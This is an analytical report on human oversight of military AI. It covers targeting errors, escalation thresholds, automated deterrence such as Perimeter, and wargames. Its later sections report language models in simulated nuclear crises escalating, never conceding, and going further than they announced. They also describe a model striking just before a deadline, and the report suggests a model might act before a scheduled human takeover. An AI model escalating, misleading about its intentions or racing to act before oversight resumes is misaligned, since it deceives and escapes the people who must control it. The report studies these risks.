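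Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their sources. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while knowing less about where the data came from. Petrov could doubt the alarm partly because he worked directly with the system and knew its weaknesses. Someone in the Kremlin would have known much less about the system.

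Early checks have problems too. The analyst who queried the chatbot was an early human check and did not notice the error. Defense One (2026) describes research in which people who used chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers. An early checker also has far more material to review, most of which will never matter, and seldom knows what it will be used for. An analyst who updated a record about a building in Minab in 2019 could not have known that the building would become a target in 2026.

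A late check can catch errors from every source, including bad data, a faulty analysis, a poor choice of action, or a wrong digit in the coordinates. It can also catch changes that happened after the analysis, such as a school bus that has just parked next to the target. An early check cannot catch mistakes made after it. There are also fewer cases to review at the late stage, and the reviewer knows what is at stake.

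These advantages depend on the late checker being able to find the error. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposed strikes are mistakes. In 20, the information or the analysis is wrong. In the other ten, the facts are right but someone has chosen a bad action or prepared it wrongly. Suppose also that an early checker catches 60 per cent of the errors in information and analysis, while a late checker, who sees mostly summaries, catches 30 per cent of errors of every kind.

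| Arrangement | Missed errors in information or analysis | Missed errors in the action | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Early check only | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Late check only | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Late check with independent evidence | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Both, late checker sees summaries | About 6 | 7 | About 13 |
| Both, late checker has independent evidence | About 3 | 7 | About 10 |

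The numbers are invented, and the rows with two checks assume that an error which fools one checker is no more likely than others to fool the next. In general, if s is the share of errors that arise before the early check, e is the share of those that it catches, and l is the share of all errors that the late check catches, the early check does better when

s × e > l

Here that is 0.67 × 0.6, or 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Independent evidence reverses the result: in the table, it raises the late checker's success with wrong information from 30 to 60 per cent, so the late check alone misses fewer errors than the early one. Having both checks is better still, unless the late checker relaxes because they assume someone has already verified everything.

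Evidence is independent if whatever made the original information wrong would not also make the evidence wrong. For Brzezinski, that meant other warning systems. For the ship, it meant the intelligence the analyst had given the chatbot, which was less independent because the officials would have missed an error in the intelligence itself. For Minab, it could have meant a recent commercial satellite image.

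The American response to Minab is difficult to judge on this point. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Keating reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could be a large improvement if the software compares old records with new images, or warns that a record has not been updated since 2015. But if it only rereads the same database, it will identify the same military facility again. A person could approve the target in either case, and would feel more confident after the second review.

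### Compulsory checkpoints at escalation thresholds

Nobody can examine the evidence behind every action, so a designer has to decide which actions a person should check. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes compulsory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, along with outputs that people can understand and decision logs that auditors can inspect. Commanders would adjust the machines' autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when risk is high and less when time is short. Annett and Giordano work at the US National Defense University, but the views are their own.

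The idea is appealing because it saves human attention for the decisions that could start or widen a war. It is also unfinished, because Annett and Giordano do not define any thresholds and report no test of whether the checkpoints would slow escalation or catch mistakes. The cases of 2026 give some idea of which thresholds might work.

A threshold for human review is more dependable if it rests on facts that the machine's analysis cannot easily get wrong, such as the type of weapon, the identity of the other state or the distance from the nearest town. For example, a rule could require an officer to review the evidence before American forces boarded any ship belonging to a nuclear power. That rule would have applied to the Chinese ship whatever the chatbot wrote about its cargo, because it depends on the ship's nationality and the planned action. A rule requiring review before any strike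 on a school would not have triggered one at Minab, because the record wrongly described the school as a military site.

A broad threshold, such as requiring review of every cruise missile strike in a built-up area, would have covered the school. But it might also have covered hundreds of other targets that day, and officers with hundreds of compulsory reviews to do may stop reading the cases.

The rule about urgency can also conflict with the rule about risk. A report of incoming nuclear missiles is both high-risk and urgent, so Annett and Giordano's model gives one reason for more human involvement and another for less. They don't explain which should prevail. Decisions about nuclear weapons should probably have more human involvement, because few errors would be worse than a mistaken launch. A gun defending a ship against a single missile may need less.

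A checkpoint also needs a rule about what the person must examine. Annett and Giordano want people to be able to understand, challenge and override a machine's outputs, and they warn that a machine can narrow a decision before human review begins by selecting the options. But an officer could satisfy a compulsory checkpoint by reading a summary and pressing yes. A stricter checkpoint would require the officer to open at least one original source and find out who, or what, had drawn the main conclusion from it. In the case of the ship, asking who had identified the cargo might have been enough to reveal the chatbot's role.

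Thresholds could also require humans to decide whether the whole campaign makes sense, which checks on individual strikes leave out. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems are meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. An officer who checks one strike at a time may approve each for good reasons without ever considering the campaign as a whole. The number of targets reached 13,000 after a month, so a compulsory review after every 1,000 would have made commanders consider the campaign 13 times, although they might still have reached the same conclusion.

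A threshold can depend on harm that has already happened instead of harm a machine predicts. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* complains that no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. According to 凤凰网, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the deaths at Minab. About 12,000 of the month's targets were still to come. Even a one-day pause might have let analysts check the remaining targets against recent images and find other outdated records, but it would also have given Iranian forces a day to move their missiles and prepare an attack.

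## How an opponent responds to a human check

Opponents watch how the other side makes decisions and plan around what they believe they see. The same human veto can therefore restrain a rival, encourage it or make no difference, depending on what the rival believes about it. Iran, for example, would have seen a day's pause after the strike on Minab and could have used it.

Suppose a navy draws a line around an island and threatens to fire on any ship that crosses it. Let q be the chance, in the rival government's estimate, that the navy would really fire. If the rival gains V by crossing safely and loses L if the navy fires, crossing pays on average only when

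q < V / (V + L)

If the loss is three times the gain, the rival crosses when it puts q, the chance of being fired on, below 25 per cent. It may think that an admiral would approve the shot in 20 per cent of cases, because sinking a ship could start a war, and that an automatic system would fire in 90 per cent. It would then cross if it expected an admiral to decide, but not if it expected an automatic system to.

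The rival's decision depends on what it believes about the navy's arrangement, even if that belief is wrong. If an admiral holds a veto that the rival doesn't know about, the rival stays back anyway. If the navy has secretly removed the admiral, the rival crosses because it believes somebody will hesitate, and the machine probably sinks the rival's ship.

### The argument for removing the human

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can strengthen its position in a dispute by giving up some of its own freedom to choose. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Applied to weapons, the argument goes like this:

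1. An opponent backs down only if it thinks the other side may well carry out its threat.
2. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the side that made it, so a person with a last-minute veto may not go through with it.
3. A machine fires when its sensors report that the conditions hold, whatever the cost, unless its designers have programmed it to weigh the cost.
4. The opponent knows that the machine is on and that nobody can call it off.
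5. The opponent therefore backs down, and does so early, because it gains nothing by waiting for the other side's nerve to fail.

Schelling imagined a "little black box" that might start a nuclear war on any given day and would keep running until the opponent gave in. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes Schelling's reasoning that the more automatic such a threat is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". If the box has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war each day, the total risk is about 2 per cent for an opponent who gives in after two days and 26 per cent for one who holds out for 30.

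Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis in *When Speed Kills* (2019) by imagining an automated version of the American blockade. If the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been certain that the blockading ships would fire, he could not have hoped that President Kennedy would back down, and might have turned his own ships back at once. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same subject, Horowitz concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control. The blockade is a useful example because it largely separates the two. Cargo ships take hours to reach a line, so Kennedy had time to decide, and automation would mainly have removed his ability to change his mind.

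On 25 October 1962 the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the blockade line, and once the Americans had identified it, Kennedy let it sail on to Cuba without being boarded. Ships programmed to stop everything would have fired on a tanker that carried no missiles. Designers could have written an exception for tankers, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and each exception would have given Khrushchev another way to test the blockade.

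The step most likely to fail is making sure the opponent knows the machine is on. Herman Kahn, who described the steering-wheel trick in *On Escalation*, pointed out that it fails if the other driver isn't watching or if both drivers try it. If two navies each hand their side of a dispute to machines, both have committed to not giving way, and they will collide if both keep that commitment.

### A secret Soviet system

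The Soviet Union reportedly built something close to Schelling's box but kept it secret. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* compares former officers' accounts of the system, called Perimeter and nicknamed "Dead Hand". It was to be switched on in a crisis, after which sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch codes to the missile silos.

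*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as an example of a commitment that was automatic and largely irrevocable. The officers' accounts describe something less extreme, because people in the bunker still had to act. The system was a form of pre-delegation, in which an automatic trigger moved the decision from the country's leaders, who were presumed dead, to much more junior officers. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union never put the system into service.

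According to the officers, Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leadership. Keeping it secret would have made no sense if the purpose was to frighten the United States. A leader who receives an unclear warning of attack may feel pressure to launch before the missiles are destroyed on the ground. If retaliation will happen anyway, that leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. By automating a late step in the chain, Perimeter may therefore have protected an earlier human check. But because it was secret, American planners might have believed they could prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership.

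### A survey of British voters and politicians

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the argument for automation on people who might face an automated threat. In September 2023, they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Respondents first read a version in which President Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft, then one in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. About half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

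Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to this effect. People who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the computer group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the Putin group.

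The first survey explicitly told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they put the same wording to 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read all three versions.

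| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimate of the chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the one under Putin's control, and no more likely to cause an accident. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people in a group this size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a computer.

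This is decent evidence that automation can make some people more willing to back down, though, at least among politicians, not for the reason in Schelling's argument. Most of the effect on MPs came from the explicit threat, which a human can also make. The threat raised opposition by 0.39 points, and automation added 0.18. The experiment also removed the hardest question, whether the system was on, by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed it, and no participant faced a real invasion.

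In this scenario, ending the crisis early means that Britain declines to use its missiles and aircraft after Russia invades an ally, and Russia may keep what it took. A believable threat helps whoever makes it, so an automated threat could reduce the fighting in one crisis and encourage the next invasion.

### The argument for keeping the human

Ships sometimes cross lines by mistake, and sensors sometimes report crossings that never happened. A person with a veto may recognise the mistake and hold fire, but a machine that nobody can call off fires anyway. The other side then has a reason to fire back, even though it intended no provocation. A government that can't stop its own weapons also can't credibly promise to stop shooting. Making the machine impossible to call off makes the threat believable, but it can also start a war by accident and keep it going.

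Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, illustrates both dangers with invented scenarios. In one, the United States replaces its soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with autonomous weapons. South Korea doubts that the United States would go to war over lost robots, so the Americans program the weapons to cut off contact with their commanders and strike if enough North Korean troops cross the border. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that neither government wanted.

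In another scenario, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and both sides then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. One of the submarines, which nobody can contact, then sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. Leys connects this to another of Schelling's points, that a threat works only if the opponent believes that complying will stop the punishment.

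If a machine fired the first shot, both governments may find it easier to treat it as a malfunction, which Leys thinks could let leaders back down without losing face. Johnson similarly argues that threats neither leader controls are less of a test of will, so backing down does less harm to a leader's reputation. But both ideas depend on the opponent's goodwill, and survey respondents tend to keep blaming the leaders who used the weapon.

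A rough calculation combines the two arguments. Suppose that when an admiral decides, rivals cross the line in 40 per cent of crises and the admiral fires in a fifth of those, so shooting breaks out in 8 per cent of crises. Suppose that when a machine decides, rivals cross in only 5 per cent of crises and the machine fires in nine-tenths of those, so shooting breaks out in 4.5 per cent. If a crisis lasts ten days and the machine has a 1 per cent chance each day of firing on a false alarm, its figure rises to about 14 per cent. On these assumptions, automation reduces the shooting only if the daily chance of a false alarm is below about one in 270.

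These figures are invented, and they overstate the admiral's reliability by assuming the admiral never fires on a false alarm. They also treat every shot as equally bad. Still, they show that someone who favours automation would have to establish both that opponents cross less often and that the machine is very reliable in a situation its designers have never been able to observe.

### Striking first, and permission in advance

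Supporters of automation also reply that a slow human check can itself be dangerous. If a country needs 20 minutes to approve retaliation and an attack would destroy its leaders or its missiles in 10, an opponent might hope to win by attacking first. Anticipating this, the country may decide to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or give junior commanders permission in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances. A strict approval rule may therefore last only until a crisis, when it matters most.

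New weapons may add to the pressure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, which hypersonic glide weapons could cut to less than ten. These weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later, even though they fly little faster than older long-range missiles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that fast conventional wars may create similar pressure, because a government could fear losing before it has time to think. AI could restore some of the lost time by speeding up detection.

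The temptation is much weaker for a country with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate even after an enemy's best attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Let h be the chance that approval comes before the attack lands, and s the chance that enough weapons, and someone able to order their use, survive it. If the leaders are willing to retaliate, the chance that they can is

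R = h + (1 − h)s

If nothing would survive, s is zero and R depends entirely on speed. Automation that raises h from 50 to 100 per cent then raises R by the same amount. If s is 95 per cent, the same change raises R only from 97.5 to 100 per cent. In that case, the attacker has almost nothing to gain by striking first, and the defender loses very little by giving a person time to decide.

Horowitz concludes that the more confidence a country has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. On this view, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States to take such risks. The logic is persuasive, but Horowitz presents it as a prediction because hardly any evidence exists yet. Perimeter also suggests that this confidence requires more than surviving missiles. Soviet leaders feared that nobody would be left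 to order retaliation, so s has to include the chain of command.

AI might also make second-strike forces less secure by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will happen easily, because the launchers would keep moving while the attacker's missiles were in flight, and tracking submarines would take many sensors and better batteries as well as better software.

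A secure second strike does not remove the reason to automate a threat made for conquest. A country with perfectly safe submarines could still want to seize Estonia. A single warship also has no second strike, since it may sink if it waits too long. A navy can get some of the same protection by keeping other ships out of the enemy's reach, so that it can still respond after losing the first exchange.

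### Whether an outsider can tell

A missile looks the same in flight whether or not an officer approved it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* considers a country that automates its threat but cannot prove that it has done so. It compares the country to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, and so loses control of the car without the other driver knowing.

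It is hard to prove that a threat is automated because the relevant facts are in software. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect governments to refuse to share the code in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to falsely claim that their threats are automated, so opponents may discount the claim. A public announcement would at least put a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages could help confirm the claim.

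Complete proof may not be necessary, though. In the example of the navy's line, suppose the rival thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a machine is in charge. Its estimate of q is then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

This is above the 25 per cent threshold at which crossing stops being worthwhile, so even a doubtful claim could deter the rival from crossing. The result depends on how close the rival was to staying back anyway. If it thought an admiral would fire in only 5 per cent of cases, the same 10 per cent suspicion would raise q to only 13.5 per cent, and the rival would still cross.

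The opposite claim, that a human is in control, is just as hard to check. Timing offers a little evidence. If a ship responds to an attack within a tenth of a second, nobody approved that particular shot, but a commander may have approved the whole engagement beforehand, which some governments would count as human control. If the response comes after five minutes, either a person or a machine could have made the decision, because a machine can wait.

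Published documents offer limited evidence about whether an opponent has automated nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related work by the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned AI for nuclear decisions, though a government would probably not reveal its most secret project in a public request. AI Frontiers also argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a claim of automation may be more believable from an autocrat who is known to distrust the army. Both could be right, since a machine gives a dictator more control over the officers but less over the outcome.

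Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that arms control for autonomous weapons in general would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". Inspectors can count missiles, but after they leave, somebody can add or remove an approval step in a few minutes.

### What governments have promised

Horowitz nevertheless lists four governments that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear use: France, China, Britain and the United States. Russia, with its history of Perimeter, is not on that list. The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

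AI Frontiers argues that this agreement was easy to reach because neither president would have considered the alternative. That may be true, but an easy promise can still be useful if it makes a later change of policy more embarrassing. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) makes the more serious objection that governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits.

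Under Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, which includes among these safeguards the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The safeguards also cover how weapons function and how crews confirm that an order is genuine. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a form that lawmakers normally use to state an opinion. The phrase "should not" is also weaker than the outright ban in the Senate's 2026 draft.

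The section also concentrates on what happens around and after the president's decision. An AI system could supply the warning and the list of options, and people could then carry out the president's order by hand, as the policy requires. This would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about a false alarm.

Kimball saw the summit that Presidents Trump and Xi planned for September 2026 in Washington as a chance to begin talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Outside the nuclear field, 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Horowitz says the declaration has started to create shared norms. Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Under the new agreement, governments would share information about the systems they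 deploy.

Such information would matter if an American and a Chinese destroyer met in the South China Sea. Neither captain could tell from the two governments' nuclear promises whether a person on the other ship had to approve a shot. They might look for clues in the other ship's behavior, and players in wargames have used a weapon's autonomy setting to send such a signal.

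## Wargames and simulations

In a wargame, people or programs play the sides in an invented crisis, and researchers record what they do. Researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one feature of it. To learn how a human veto affects escalation, they could randomly assign teams to approval, monitoring or audit, give every team the same opponent, and measure how long each crisis takes to reach the first shot. The best-known games have each done only part of this. In some, the players decided how much control to keep, and in others nobody had a veto.

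### Autonomy settings as signals

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Players commanded autonomous systems and could choose how autonomous they were, using the settings to show resolve and commitment.

As in the game of chicken, a player who wants to look determined has a reason to remove the human officer from the decision chain. Putting the officer back could signal peaceful intent, but only if the other side notices. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain's switch to manual control of a gun has no effect as a signal if the other ship's software tracks only range and speed.

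RAND also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. This is weak evidence for the comparison between future wars and flash crashes, because the game was exploratory and, in any wargame, the organisers' rules determine how fast the machines react and what happens when two of them meet. Separating the effect of speed from that of the scenario would require running the same crisis again with slower machines.

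### Experts choose who fires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the Stanford game, which offered players a more explicit choice. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. A damaged destroyer is trying to return to port, and militia members have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The American crews are overworked and cannot respond quickly enough to so many boats and aircraft. The 214 players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or universities. They formed 48 teams and played senior officials who advise the President.

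The carrier group had a new AI system that linked the defences of all its ships. It could run by itself or leave the final decision to fire to a person. According to the players' briefing, full autonomy made the system 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat because it engaged targets faster, so players knew roughly how much effectiveness they would lose by keeping a human veto. The President's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

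Each team could recommend any combination of seven orders. One let the AI choose targets and fire. Another let the AI choose targets but left firing to a human, which is an approval design, and a third left both decisions to a human. The other four were to fire at nearby Chinese vessels, to hold fire until the Chinese fired first, to hold fire unless the President approved, and to hold fire at all costs. A team could therefore give two people a veto over the same shot, one aboard the ship and one in Washington.

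The researchers told some teams that tests had found the AI 70 to 85 per cent accurate at assessing threats, and told the others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well trained the crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations.

This is surprising, since one would expect people to keep closer control of a less reliable machine. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft, for example, relied more on an adviser described as well tested. But with about 24 teams in each group, the Stanford game could reliably detect only large differences. If 31 per cent of experts would choose automatic fire with the worse system and 69 per cent with the better one, a study of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

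In the second half of the game, the President switched the system on regardless of what the team had advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. These deaths occurred whether a team had insisted on an officer's approval or chosen automatic fire. This kept the second half comparable between teams, but the game can therefore show only which vetoes experts prefer, not whether those vetoes prevent deaths. The speed of escalation was not measured in the game either.

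The second half offers some evidence about what happens after a machine's mistake. Some teams learned that China had called for calm and withdrawn its boats, while others learned that it was using the incident to claim control of the sea and air around Taiwan. The teams' responses depended on which account they received. Whether a misfire leads to war may therefore depend as much on the other side's reaction as on the misfire itself. However, every team faced a misfire, so the game offered no comparison with a deliberate attack.

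Lamparth and colleagues also found that teams tended to be consistent. The chance of aggressive actions in the second half was 94 per cent after aggressive actions in the first half and 65 per cent after de-escalatory ones. This measure cannot show whether teams that kept a veto were less aggressive, because it counts all three ways of controlling the weapon as aggressive. A team that left every decision to a human gets the same mark as one that let the AI fire. Gathering foreign intelligence also counts as aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues call their classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

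### Not knowing the rival's machines

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what players knew about a rival's military AI. In early 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green, an imaginary country whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening a small ally. One group knew the extent of Purple's military AI, while the other knew that Purple had such AI but not how much or how Purple used it. The study did not vary the human's position, and players generally assumed that human leaders were in charge on both sides.

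In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military moves. On average, the two groups chose about equally severe responses. The group that knew more picked the mildest signals ten times, while the group that knew less picked them four times and favoured moderate ones, apparently to test what Purple could do. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in later rounds.

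The two groups differed significantly only in the third round, after Purple had struck military bases and early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes. Those who did not know retaliated harder, though still without nuclear weapons, because they thought a stronger strike would end the crisis sooner.

CSIS is much less alarmed than RAND. It concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, and that the national security community should "stop worrying about Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The game does not fully support these conclusions. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the similarity between them cannot show that AI makes no difference. Testing that would require a third group facing a rival without AI, a comparison CSIS suggests for future games. Purple's moves also followed a script that took players up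 the escalation ladder whatever they did. Because the organisers set the pace, the game could not test whether machine speed causes escalation, as RAND concluded it did.

Some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. In effect, this would impose a delay on an opponent that had not chosen it. But players worried that cutting communications would leave Purple's software working from old information, and CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off an automatic system like the Soviet "Dead Hand".

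### When the human is at the end of a radio link

In another RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game about small ground battles between American and Russian forces. Players could compare crewed, remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles.

Compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. The result does not show that human control leads to defeat, because the crewed vehicles did better. The radio link is the likelier problem, since the game's rules included enemy jamming, although Tarraf and colleagues did not set out to isolate that cause.

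A naval officer's veto over a distant drone depends on a similar communications link. If the drone needs the officer's approval to fire, jamming the link disarms it, because no permission can reach it. If the officer only monitors the drone and steps in to stop it, a jammed drone keeps firing unless its designers programmed it to stop when it loses contact. An enemy can therefore change how much control a human has by jamming the link, without touching the software.

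Tarraf and colleagues' game started after the battle had begun, so it measured fighting performance rather than escalation. But players often used the robotic vehicles explicitly as bait, which is relevant to how a battle might begin. A commander may send a robot where nobody would send a crew. This puts fewer soldiers at risk but could also bring opposing forces into contact more often.

### Games between AI models

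Games with experts are expensive, and few teams can play them. Researchers have therefore used language models as players, since the models can play the same crisis repeatedly. No human can refuse a move in this version, so the games show what a human check would have to deal with, but not how well it would work.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the early reference point. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises its design. In each run, a single model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, with scores from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. The study tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with ten runs for each starting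 scenario.

All five models escalated at first, and none reduced the tension over a run. They tended to build up arms and escalated unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences, performed worst. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most models produced some. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

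*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

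Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options and gave each a score that the models could not see. Complete surrender scored −95 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons scored 450, while a threat of strategic nuclear strikes on the enemy's homeland scored 850, so a higher score doesn't always mean more destruction.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

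An officer responding to one of these models would also have had trouble predicting its moves. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of moves. The officer would therefore have learned to trust its announcements early on, shortly before they became unreliable.

Payne measures the pace of escalation only in turns, which have no fixed length in hours. The turn on which players take their first nuclear step can be a poor guide to how fast they escalate afterwards. Two copies of Claude took their first nuclear step on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 took theirs on turn 6 but had not gone beyond nuclear signalling when the game ended at the 40-turn limit.

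### The deadline effect

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended apart from the 40-turn limit, and in the other 12 the scenario set a deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest scores was 900 in those games, between a threat of strategic strikes and a final nuclear warning, compared with 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline.

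In one game about regime survival, one model held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 19, just before the end. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing the other model's record of not following through.

The deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne acknowledges that the deadline was part of the scenario and was not varied separately. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were mostly about alliances and shifts of power, while many of its games with deadlines were about regime survival or fear of a first strike. Such scenarios might make a model more aggressive even without a deadline. Running each scenario with and without one would be an easy way to settle the question.

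The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 played five open-ended games, including the one against itself, and eight with a deadline. Two of the eight peaks were accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised attack, and it raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to all-out nuclear war. Replacing those two peaks with the moves GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the median with a deadline from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175, so the accidents don't explain the change.

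The effect may not apply to other models. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both kinds of game, so it had less room to rise. The deadline was the last turn on which a losing side could recover, and the models did not have to decide any faster as it approached.

This matters for human checks because some checks create deadlines. If human commanders are due to take over at noon, a machine that is losing at 11:50 has ten minutes left to change the result. It might act before the takeover, as GPT-5.2 did before its deadline and as traders do when they rush to sell before a halt. Nobody has tested whether an approaching human takeover has this effect on a model, but Payne's result is a good reason to test it before relying on a scheduled takeover.

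A human veto could have caught the accidents only if it applied to the final order or to the weapons themselves. An officer who reviewed GPT-5.2's choice of 725 would have seen a plan for limited strikes on military targets, because the program turned it into all-out war only afterwards.

### Small changes to settings and instructions

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation without putting a human between the model and its actions. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed the model's settings or added up to 50 words to its instructions. Humans influenced the model only before the crisis, as in pre-delegation.

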